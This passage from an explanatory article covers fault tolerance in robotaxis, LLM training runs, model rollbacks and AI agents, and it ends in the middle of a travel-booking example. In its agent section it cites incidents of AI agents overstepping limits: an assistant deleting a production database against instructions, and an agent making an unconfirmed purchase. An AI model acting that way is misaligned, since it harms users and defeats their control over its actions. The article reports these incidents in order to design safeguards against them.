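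Employing 80 operators every day in case of a power cut would be expensive, so it is usually better to reduce the number of requests. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. If this reduced the rate in the example from 6 requests an hour to 0.5, the work would occupy 6.7 operators, and ten could probably cope.

An operator could also answer once for all the cars at the same intersection. If there are 300 dark intersections and each answer is valid for an hour, five operators are enough. But one wrong answer then affects every car that passes, which creates a common-cause failure.

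The same problem arises with other fallbacks. A clerk who normally checks 114 flagged invoices a month may receive thousands after a scanner update. A small backup model that normally handles 5% of requests may have to handle all of them when the main model fails. A team should therefore size a fallback for the largest event that could trigger many alarms together, rather than for the average number of alarms.

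Recovery also needs spare capacity. After Cloudflare restored the correct file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed its customer dashboard, and some users could not log in between 14:40 and 15:30. Programs that retry should wait a random and increasing time between attempts, so that they do not all retry at once. Monitoring can also add to the load. During the outage, Cloudflare's debugging tools used so much processor time that they slowed the network's responses.

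### Timeouts and watchdogs

A timeout limits how long a program waits for an answer. A watchdog is a separate timer that a component must keep resetting while it runs. If the component fails to reset it in time, the watchdog triggers a fixed action, such as a restart or a stop. Both respond to a missing signal whatever the cause, so they can handle faults that nobody anticipated.

A timeout that is too short causes false alarms. Suppose a server sends each of 400 cars ten messages a second, and 1% of the messages are lost at random. If a car raises an alarm after three missing messages in a row, the fleet will have about 14 false alarms an hour. Waiting for five reduces this to about one a month and delays detection of a real loss of contact by only 0.2 seconds.

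Real connections fail in longer stretches, for example when a car drives through a tunnel for 20 seconds. The first response to lost contact should therefore do little harm if the alarm is false. For a car that can drive without the server, a sensible sequence might be:

1. After 0.5 seconds, the car stops relying on instructions from the server and continues with its own sensors.
2. After 30 seconds, it accepts no new passengers and avoids routes on which it might need remote help.
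3. After five minutes, it drives to a suitable parking place and stops.

These times are illustrative. If the car's sensors or brakes also fail, it has to respond much faster. Adding a random delay of up to ten minutes to the third step also helps keep a server failure from sending the whole fleet looking for parking at once.

A timeout also needs a rule for what to do when no answer arrives. If a car stopped at an intersection gets no reply to a Waymo-style request for confirmation within 30 seconds, treating silence as approval would defeat the purpose of asking, and waiting indefinitely would block the intersection. A safer rule would let the car pull over if it can see a clear space, and otherwise move its request to the front of the queue.

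A watchdog can clear a temporary error by restarting the component, but a program that crashes because of a bad file will read the same file and crash again. The watchdog should therefore count the restarts. After three crashes within a minute, for instance, it could start the program with the last file that worked.

The watchdog must also be able to act without the component it watches. If a car's main computer stops working, it can no longer look for a safe place to stop. Beforehand, the computer can regularly send a short stopping route to a separate brake and steering controller. The controller of Sinha and colleagues likewise prepared its fallback plan before any alarm. The stored route is useful only for a few seconds, because other vehicles soon move into it.

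### Stay put or move to a safer place

Supporters of an immediate stop can point out that it works without a diagnosis and requires very little from the damaged system. It also removes the car's speed, which is its main danger to others. Industry insiders quoted by HK01 said the stop in Wuhan was probably a deliberate safety measure. In the Cruise accident, the pedestrian would not have been dragged if the car had stayed still. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone is, including anyone who might be underneath.

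Critics object that a stopped car can still be in danger and endanger others. Before the accident, San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work. In Wuhan, the stops left people stranded among fast-moving traffic. Koopman accepts part of this argument too, and thinks it desirable for robotaxis to leave traffic lanes quickly when there has been no collision.

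Much of this disagreement comes from having different faults in mind, and a simple comparison can separate them. Let a be the risk of a collision per minute while the car is stopped in its lane, and b the risk per minute in a safer place. Help arrives after T minutes. Driving to the safer place takes t minutes, with a risk of m per minute in the car's present condition. Moving is better if

m·t + b·T < a·T,

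which is the same as

m < (a − b)·T/t.

The table uses illustrative values. The safer place is 600 metres away, a 1.2-minute drive at 30 km/h, and the risk there is 0.005% per minute. The risk in the lane is 0.1% per minute on an expressway and 0.01% per minute on a quiet street. For simplicity, T is the same in both places and excludes the driving time.

| Where the car is | Time until help arrives | Moving is better if its risk per minute is below |
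|---|---|---|
| Expressway | 30 minutes | 2.4% |
| Expressway | 2 hours | 9.5% |
| Quiet street | 30 minutes | 0.13% |

If a car has only lost contact with its server, driving may be hardly riskier than usual, so it should move in all three cases. If a dirty camera raises the risk to 1% per minute, the car should leave the expressway but stop on the quiet street. If a person may be trapped underneath, moving the car could injure them, so it should stay where it is and, on an expressway, warn approaching traffic.

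A long wait for help makes moving more attractive, so a company with too few operators or recovery staff has a weaker case for stopping its cars in their lanes. The comparison treats all collisions as equally serious, but a crash into a stationary car on an expressway is likely to be worse than one at 30 km/h, which is a further reason to move.

When the fault is unknown, the car cannot know m exactly, but the designer can set rules in advance based on what the car can still check. One possible set of rules for a robotaxi is:

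- If there has been any contact with an object that might be a person, the car stays still until someone has checked the scene.
- If the steering or brakes do not respond as commanded, the car brakes with whatever still works and switches on its hazard lights.
- If one sensor has failed but the others agree that the way is clear, the car drives slowly to the nearest safe place.
- If only the connection to the server has failed, the car continues on its own and then parks.

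If more than one of these rules applies, the one listed first should take priority, so a car that may have hit someone stays still even if it has also lost its connection. If none applies, the car could slow down and switch on its hazard lights, but move to the roadside only if an independent sensor shows that the path is clear. If it can't confirm that within a few seconds, it should stop in its lane and call for help.

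## Restoring an earlier state of a training run or a deployed model

After a fault, a training run can go back to saved weights, and a team can replace a deployed model with the previous version. Rolling back often works before anyone has found the cause.

### Checkpoint and restart

To train a large language model, thousands of GPUs (the processors that do most of the calculation) repeat the same step many thousands of times. In each step, they process a batch of text, calculate corrections to the weights (called gradients), add up these corrections, and update the weights. Most systems need every GPU for every step, so one broken GPU stops the whole run.

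A training run saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and restarts from the latest one after a failure. A checkpoint contains the weights, the running averages that the update rule uses, and the position in the training data. Without the position, the run would skip some text or train on it twice.

Let δ be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, M the mean time between failures, and τ the working time between two checkpoints. Saving takes up a share of about δ/τ of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs another τ/(2M). The total is smallest when the two losses are equal, and this gives Young's formula:

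τ = √(2δM).

If a run fails every 3 hours on average and saving takes 1 minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. Saving and lost work then take up 10.5% of the time. The interval doesn't have to be exact, since saving every 30 minutes would raise that only to 11.7%, but saving every hour would raise it to 18%. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) points out that the formula is an approximation, valid only if saving and restarting take little time compared with the average time between failures. That average is inversely proportional to the number of machines, so a run on twice as many machines fails twice as often.

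### What large training runs report

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on an earlier generation of models, counts 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours, which is close to the example above. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on effective training.

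*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that keeps the company's training jobs running. Over three months, ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 jobs. About 72% came with a clear error message, and 17% were deliberate restarts to change code or data. The other 11% had no clear message, and in most of these the job had stopped making progress. One three-month job on 9,600 GPUs had 175 incidents and spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

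ByteRobust prioritizes removing suspect machines quickly over finding the exact cause. When a job hangs, it may replace a whole group of eight machines although only one or two are faulty. This wastes six or seven good machines for a while but gets thousands of GPUs working again. It keeps a few spare machines ready. For a job on 1,024 machines, four spares cover 99% of cases.

If replacing machines doesn't help, ByteRobust tries a plain restart, then an earlier version of the training code. As a last resort, it looks for the faulty machine by repeating part of the training in separate groups of machines. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The system first tests six groups of consecutive numbers, and the group 12–15 fails. It then regroup the machines by their remainder after division by 6, and the group 1, 7, 13, 19 fails. This points to machine 13, the only one in both failing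 groups. Across 19 large jobs, removing a machine straight after an automatic check resolved 33% of failures, restarting resolved 23%, and returning to older code resolved 9%, while 1.2% needed the group test.

ByteRobust also shortens the pause for each save by copying the training state to the memory of other machines while the GPUs continue to work. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, each save stopped the training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for an ordinary blocking save. With a failure every 3 hours, Young's formula then gives an interval of 21 seconds between saves. That is about one training step on a very large cluster, and ByteRobust can save after every step.

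On still larger clusters, restarts waste more time than lost work does. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs used 95–97% of its time effectively. For 100,000 GPUs, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which would leave only 44% of the time used effectively. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a lower estimated failure rate of one every 30 minutes, which matches the Llama 3 rate scaled to that size.

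The Meta team divides the GPUs into replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a full copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its replica stops and the others continue. The repaired replica copies the weights from a healthy one and sends a gradient of zero for the current step. It then receives the sum of all the gradients and makes the same update as the others, so it has the same weights again. In a test on about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay per failure from 10 minutes to 3, which would raise effective training time to 80%. Google uses a similar method. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a local failure delays training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and training continues at about 97% of its normal speed during the repair.

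Faults are much easier to handle on small clusters. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports 21 faults in three months on about 800 GPUs, and restarting a machine usually solved the problem within minutes. The recovery methods are hard to rank because the companies use different hardware and count productive time differently. *FailBench* (2026) notes that no earlier published study had compared the methods on one cluster with the same faults.

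### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip computes a wrong number without reporting an error, so later calculations use that number. Since training adds up the gradients from all the GPUs, one wrong gradient can change the weights on every machine.

Google's first *Gemini* (2023) report expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) mentions six such interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, which fits that rate. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions (5.5% of the total). Salpekar's team traced all 37 to seven machines, after investigations lasting hours to days. Restoring a checkpoint would have repaired the weights but left those machines in the run to cause more damage.

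The harm depends on which bit is wrong. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this for the 16-bit number format that many training runs use. One flipped bit can turn a gradient of 0.001 into 0.256, which can push the weights far off course. Another turns it into practically zero, which loses only one small correction. *TrainSDC* therefore scales up the gradients so that more of the possible flips make a number smaller instead of larger.

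A monitor can track the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) and the size of the gradients. In the *Gemini 2.5* run, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious values and compared the results. It repeated about 0.25% of the steps, and 6% of these repeats revealed a real hardware error. Most alarms were therefore false, but each false alarm required only one extra step. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also found that repeating the latest step after an alarm effectively limited the damage, in models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

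Some corruption hardly shows in these signals. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the loss could stay close to that of a healthy run while the weights drifted away. Different weights aren't necessarily worse, but Xia and colleagues found lasting harm when they corrupted different parts of two small language models during training. Errors in the numbers that determine how strongly the model links one word to another changed the loss only slightly at first but did the most damage by the end. Errors elsewhere caused larger jumps in the loss that mostly faded. The researchers therefore compute the first group of numbers twice and monitor the rest. Together, these protections slowed the training of two larger models by 1.7–6.8%. Computing a number twice on the same chip doesn't help if a permanent defect produces the same wrong result both times.

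### Checking a matrix multiplication with sums

Most of the work in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In 1984, Huang and Abraham published a way to check a multiplication without repeating it. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The method adds a third row to A with the sum of each column, (4 6), and a third column to B with the sum of each row, 11 and 15. Multiplying the two enlarged matrices gives:

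| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The top-left 2×2 block is the product of A and B. If the calculation is correct, every row and column of the block adds up to its checksum, for example 19 + 22 = 41.

Now suppose the chip computes 47 instead of 43. Row 2 adds up to 97 instead of 93, and column 1 adds up to 66 instead of 62. Both sums are too large by 4, so the wrong number must be where row 2 and column 1 meet, and the program can correct it to 43 without a restart.

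For a 2×2 matrix, the check more than doubles the number of multiplications, from 8 to 18. For n×n matrices, it increases the number by a fraction of only about 2/n, or 0.05% when n is 4,096, although forming and comparing the sums also takes time. Computers round their results, so the sums in a real training run never match perfectly. The program therefore has to allow a small difference, and it misses errors smaller than that. The check also misses any error that was in A or B before the program calculated the sums. One recent tool that Xia and colleagues cite uses the method to find and correct extreme errors in part of a language model.

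### When every saved copy is damaged

A checkpoint is useful only if the run saved it before the corruption began. *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) describes the simplest case, in which an error occurs just before a save and the system detects it just after. The latest checkpoint is then damaged, but the one before it is clean. Two checkpoints are enough if detection never takes longer than one interval. In general, if detection can take a time L and the run saves a checkpoint every T, it must keep at least

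⌈L/T⌉ + 1

checkpoints, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

Wan and colleagues needed more than 8 hours of testing to find the machine behind one case of silent corruption. With a checkpoint every 19 minutes, a run would need 27 of them to go back that far. If it kept only the last ten, it would have none from before the error. Checkpoints of large models often take up terabytes, so keeping them all is expensive. A run can instead keep the last few, plus one for each hour of the past day and one for each earlier day. It may then lose some extra work, but it can recover from a fault that nobody noticed for weeks.

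Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, compare waiting for errors to show up with checking the state before saving it. If the check is perfect, the saved copy is always clean, but every check takes time. The best interval also changes. A check at the end of an interval reveals an error only then, so the run loses the whole interval instead of half. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) notes that the factor 2 therefore disappears from Young's formula. With v for the time needed to check and save, it becomes

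τ = √(vM).

If silent corruption occurs once a week and v is 2 minutes, the run should make a checked copy about every 142 minutes. It can still save ordinary checkpoints every 19 minutes in case of a crash. Checks can miss faults, so even a run with checked copies should keep some older ones. A standard NVIDIA diagnostic tool, for example, found only 70% of the faults in ByteDance's production clusters.

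### Releasing a new model in stages

Restoring a deployed model usually means returning to its previous version. In a staged release, the new version first handles a small share of requests, called the canary, while the old version handles the rest. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and the new version gets an additional 3% of them wrong. A 1% canary would produce 300 extra errors on the first day, compared with 30,000 if the new version handled every request.

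The team should compare both versions over the same period, because requests on a Monday morning may differ from those at the weekend. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, recommends that, before the release starts, the team fix the stopping rule and name who may stop it. The new version must stay unchanged during the trial. If it can alter records, the team may first run it on copies of requests without carrying out its actions. Repeated checks need a suitable statistical method, because a team that looks at growing results ten times, each time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 19% chance of at least one.

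Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. If a team tolerates a loss of one percentage point per update, it can lose ten points over ten updates without triggering an alarm. Lonkar therefore also compares each update with a fixed older version, and requires a separate test before anyone replaces that reference.

### Six faults at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of faults that made its service worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers the first three faults in the table, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers the others.

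| Fault | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Fix from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
| Wrong setting corrupted the output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| Compiler bug dropped likely words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |
| Lower default for reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
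| Software deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

The first fault initially sent 0.8% of short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made this much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of the programming agent Claude Code during this period had at least one misdirected message.

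The second fault made servers with Google's TPU chips assign high probabilities to words that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The third fault dated back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, it corrected what it believed was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a different bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable words then sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the server handled together. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and considered it likely on some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 requests. It couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet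 4 but rolled back the change there too. Anthropic acknowledged two of the bugs in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 9 September, five weeks after the first one began.

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, spot checks and canary deployments. It says the evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day.

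The company then developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service, where they could catch a routing error. It added a test for unexpected characters, replaced the approximate method with an exact one, and promised better tools for investigating complaints.

In the first change in 2026, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because it had sometimes reasoned for so long that its screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change after about five weeks.

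The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

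The third change was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. During the later investigation, the company removed instructions one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

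Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, and to run broad evaluations on each model whenever it changes the standing instructions. It also promised longer trials and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable. Both accounts come from Anthropic itself, and they can't show how many smaller faults it never found.

### Why small regressions escape

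Suppose the old version solves 70% of test tasks and the new one 67%. With n tasks for each version, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33)/n).

A team usually wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, which is called 80% power. The difference of 0.03 must then be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

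n = 2.80² × (0.2100 + 0.2211)/0.03² ≈ 3,760.

The team needs about 3,760 tasks for each version. With 500 tasks each, it would detect the fall only about 17% of the time.

Giving both versions the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed to compare them, because the team can ignore those on which the versions agree. If the old version alone solves 6% of the tasks and the new one alone solves 3%, about 780 tasks are enough to detect the difference.

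A fault that affects few requests is harder to see in an overall average. Suppose misdirected requests succeed 40% of the time instead of 70%. If they make up 0.8% of traffic, overall success falls only from 70% to 69.76%, and detecting this would take about 570,000 requests in each group being compared. Comparing the two types of server directly would take only about 40 short requests on each. Monitoring each model, server type and platform separately can detect a fault that a much larger overall test would miss, although more comparisons also mean more false alarms.

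### What a rollback has to restore

None of Anthropic's six faults was in the model's weights, so restoring older weights would have fixed none of them. Lonkar lists the earlier configuration, tool versions, routing and memory formats among the things a team may need for recovery. A complete rollback may have to cover:

- Weights: the earlier file, together with the software that prepares its inputs.
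- Prompts and settings: the standing instructions, the reasoning effort and the rules for choosing the next word.
- Serving software: the earlier code, compiler and any workarounds. The December workaround shows that an apparently unnecessary line can be hiding another fault.
- Caches: stored answers and intermediate results. If the service keeps answers for 24 hours, users may still receive bad ones a day after the rollback.
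- Routing: which requests go to which servers, including conversations already assigned to a faulty one.
- Memory: notes that an agent wrote while the fault was active. The older version may read and trust the wrong notes, or may not understand their new format.
- Tools: the versions of the databases and programs that the model calls.

The team should practise the whole procedure before they need it. Actions an agent has already taken in the outside world, such as sending emails, need separate treatment.

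### When the evaluator is biased

A larger test doesn't help if the evaluator consistently overrates new versions. Lonkar simulated agents that propose changes to themselves, running 3,000 campaigns of ten updates each. Each update was equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, a beneficial update raised the true score by 0.25 and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10. The system accepted an update if the evaluation showed, with high confidence, an improvement of at least 0.05.

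When the evaluator overrated every update by 0.25, harmful updates appeared to improve the score by 0.15. The system accepted at least one of them in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns would contain no harmful updates by chance, so the system probably accepted at least one in every campaign that had any. The result was the same with 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 evaluations per update. With a bias of only 0.10, harmful updates appeared to change nothing, and the system accepted none.

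Lonkar proposes scoring a separate sample with a more trustworthy method, such as an exact program or a panel of people, to estimate the evaluator's bias for each update. The system subtracts a cautious estimate of that bias before deciding whether to accept the update. This version accepted no harmful updates, but it accepted only 53–76% of the beneficial ones with samples of 5,000, compared with all of them with samples of 20,000.

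The correction works only if the separate sample resembles the main one. In another test, the bias was 0.25 in the main evaluation but 0.05 in the separate sample. Harmful updates still appeared to gain 0.10 after the correction, and the system accepted at least one in each of the 3,000 campaigns.

These results follow almost directly from the numbers Lonkar chose, and no real agent was involved. They show how a biased evaluator can do harm, but not how often it does. The danger is still plausible, because Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge overrates weaker models that share its mistakes.

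Correcting for bias also requires many scored comparisons. To detect an improvement that exceeds the required minimum by 0.10, Lonkar's cautious formulas require about 85,000 comparisons per measure for the first update, 68,000 of them scored with the more trustworthy method. The hundredth update needs about 232,000, because the procedure allows less error with each further attempt. Few teams could pay people to make that many judgments, so the procedure is most practical for tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass tests.

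## Detecting and undoing faults in language-model agents

Restoring a model's earlier weights or software changes what it does next, but does not cancel a flight that an agent has already booked. An agent is a language model inside a program that can carry out actions. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool call, such as a request to search for flights to Lisbon on 12 May. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model replies without calling a tool.

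A wrong result stays in the conversation, so every later step can build on it. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) argues that such a failure should be attributed to the whole chain of agent, connecting software and tool. For example, if the connecting software passes on only the first 10 of 40 flights, the agent reports the cheapest of those 10 as the cheapest overall, even though the search engine worked correctly.

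Tool calls also change things outside the model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two incidents. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The paper's tests of 15 models found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

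### Four faults in 1,920 trials

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how agents react when a tool goes wrong. The 24 tasks came from a public benchmark with simulated tools, including a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. In each faulty trial, the test software injected one of four faults, once:

- Timeout: the tool returned a timeout error.
- Missing tool: the software reported that the tool was no longer available.
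- Renamed parameter: the tool rejected the call because it did not recognise one of the arguments.
- Wrong value: the call succeeded, but the software altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

Kraishan used three pairs of models, from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and an ordinary one. The analysis excluded 226 of the 1,920 trials because the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool.

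A separate language model then read one tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told which trials contained a fault. Kraishan also checked whether each trial left the simulated tools in the same state as a fault-free run by the same agent model.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
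|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of those with a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how often agents detected the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded and nothing was wrong. If they would have reported a problem in the same share of wrong-value trials anyway, the wrong value itself prompted a reaction in only about 44% of the remaining trials (32 of every 73).

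The end states are harder to interpret. A model's choice of words is partly random, so even two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Against that baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The comparison ignores what the agent tells the user, so wrong values may do more harm than the almost negligible effect shown in this column. If an agent reads an account balance of 1,000 euros as 1,300 and reports the wrong figure, the account doesn't change, so the trial can still count as a recovery.

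Agents that noticed a problem did not always fix it. They recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they reacted to the fault and 55.7% of those in which they did not. When Kraishan compared only trials with the same fault, reacting was associated with better recovery, but the association weakened after adjusting for differences between models. After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, usually with changed arguments.

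### Reasoning models and reminders

The reasoning models reacted to faults an average of 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often. The difference in reactions was clearest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and was not statistically significant for DeepSeek.

Part of this gap may come from how Kraishan measured reactions. An agent that spotted a wrong value and silently worked around it counted as not noticing, and reasoning models have more opportunity to do that. Reasoning models changed course more often, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

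Kraishan also told one pair of models, the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The instruction hardly changed how often they reacted to faults. When a tool returned wrong values, they reacted in 60.6% of trials without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

One person, the study's only author, checked a sample of the judge model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 86% of them. The tools were simulated, the models were small or older, and the reasoning models had a modest reasoning budget. More than a quarter of the trials ended because the agent reached a limit of 15 tool calls. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to current agents, but other studies have found the same weakness.

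Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave models of the time a calculator that returned wrong answers to simple sums. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it, even for sums they could solve without a calculator. A warning that the tool can make mistakes helped considerably. With step-by-step reasoning, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%.

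Kraishan suggests that the warning worked there because the models had only one answer to judge, whereas an agent has to notice a wrong value while pursuing a longer plan. If so, a separate model call that checks one result at a time may work better than a general reminder, though it can also cause false alarms. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to accept or reject the calculator's answer, warnings made the smaller models reject many correct answers.

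In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 tasks with simulated tools. They varied whether the fault produced an error message and whether it went away when the agent tried again. An agent could recover by retrying, finding another route or, if there was none, stopping. The table shows average recovery rates when the instructions warned of tool failures and described ways to recover. The right-hand column is derived from the reported gaps.

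| Duration of the fault | With an error message | With a plausible wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

The warning helped every model. This may not contradict Kraishan's result, because the warning also included instructions for handling a failure, while Kraishan only asked agents to check. It helped Gemini 3.1 Pro most with temporary wrong results, raising its share of completed tasks from 7% to 43%, compared with 71% without faults.

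Increasing model size may improve recovery only slowly. Among the six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 18 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 5 in recovery.

Training for recovery looks more promising. *PALADIN* (2025) trained agents on examples of failed tool calls and how to recover from them. According to Kraishan, this raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. The training faults were execution errors, so the result is little evidence of how well agents would recover from plausible wrong values.

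### Checking results outside the model

A program can check a tool's result before the model reads it. *RITE* (2026) lists typical silent errors the program could look for: a similar but wrong item, a changed attribute, a shifted number and out-of-date data. For a flight search, the program can compare the route and dates with the request, check that the fare is positive and reject prices more than ten minutes old.

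*Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested checks of this kind on faults modelled on real incidents. The checks caught about 46% of the faults overall, including 25 of 30 that broke a rule about structured values, such as numbers and dates, but only 6 of 27 in which plausible text contained the wrong content. On 53,078 recorded responses from public tools, they raised an alarm for only 0.8%, and some of those alarms were for real errors.

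The program's low false-alarm rate matters because most results are correct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 results are silently wrong. At Kraishan's rates, the agents' own reactions would flag 59 of them, along with about 2,650 correct results. The program would flag about 46 wrong results and at most about 80 correct ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different faults, but it favours using ordinary software for routine checks and a model for text that no simple rule can check.

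### A recovery procedure

Undetected faults will remain, so the program also has to limit what an agent can damage. A careful program would follow these steps:

1. Validate each returned value before the model uses it.
2. Before an action that changes something, save the current state and write the planned action to a log. A fixed checkpoint interval, as in a training run, could miss the moment just before a payment.
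3. If nothing could undo or offset the action, ask a person first.
4. If a call fails, repeat it only when repeating is safe.
5. If the task cannot continue, restore the files, notes and settings that the program controls.
6. Compensate for effects outside the program, starting with the latest, and confirm that each compensation worked.

The fourth step needs care because a timeout doesn't show whether the action took place. Suppose 1% of 10,000 bookings time out, but half of those still go through. An agent that repeats every timed-out call will make 50 double bookings. To prevent this, the program can attach a unique key to each booking and use the same key when it retries. If the booking service supports such keys, it recognises the repeat and returns the existing booking.

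The developers should classify the tools before the agent uses them, so that the model doesn't have to do it in the middle of a failure. For a travel agent, the list might look like this:

| Action | Safe to repeat? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | Yes | Nothing to undo |
| Change the itinerary file | Yes, if the program overwrites the whole file | Restore the saved copy |
| Book a flight | Only with a unique key | Cancel it, possibly for a fee |
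| Cancel a flight | Usually | Book again, if seats remain |
| Email the itinerary | No, the recipient gets it twice | Send a correction |

Agent software covers the fifth step to different degrees. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what several systems save. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save messages, intermediate results and progress through the task. Cline, a coding agent, saves the project's files and lets the user restore them with or without the task history. E2B, which runs agents in isolated cloud environments, can save the whole file system and the memory of running programs.

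None of these systems restores a mailbox or a bank account. When LangGraph returns to an earlier checkpoint, it reruns the later steps, including their tool calls, so it can repeat a booking made after the checkpoint. Restoring recorded state also does not by itself restore the permissions that depended on it, so the program should check those permissions again before the agent continues.

### A travel booking whose third step fails

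A traveller asks an agent to book a flight, a hotel for three nights and a rental car, and says the trip makes sense only with the car. The flight costs 380 euros, with a cancellation fee of 40 euros. The hotel costs 360 euros and the car 150, both with free cancellation (the numbers are illustrative). The traveller approves these prices and the possible fee.

1. The hotel search returns a price of 120 euros a night and a total of 260. The program calculates 3 × 120 = 360, rejects the result and searches again. This time the total is right.
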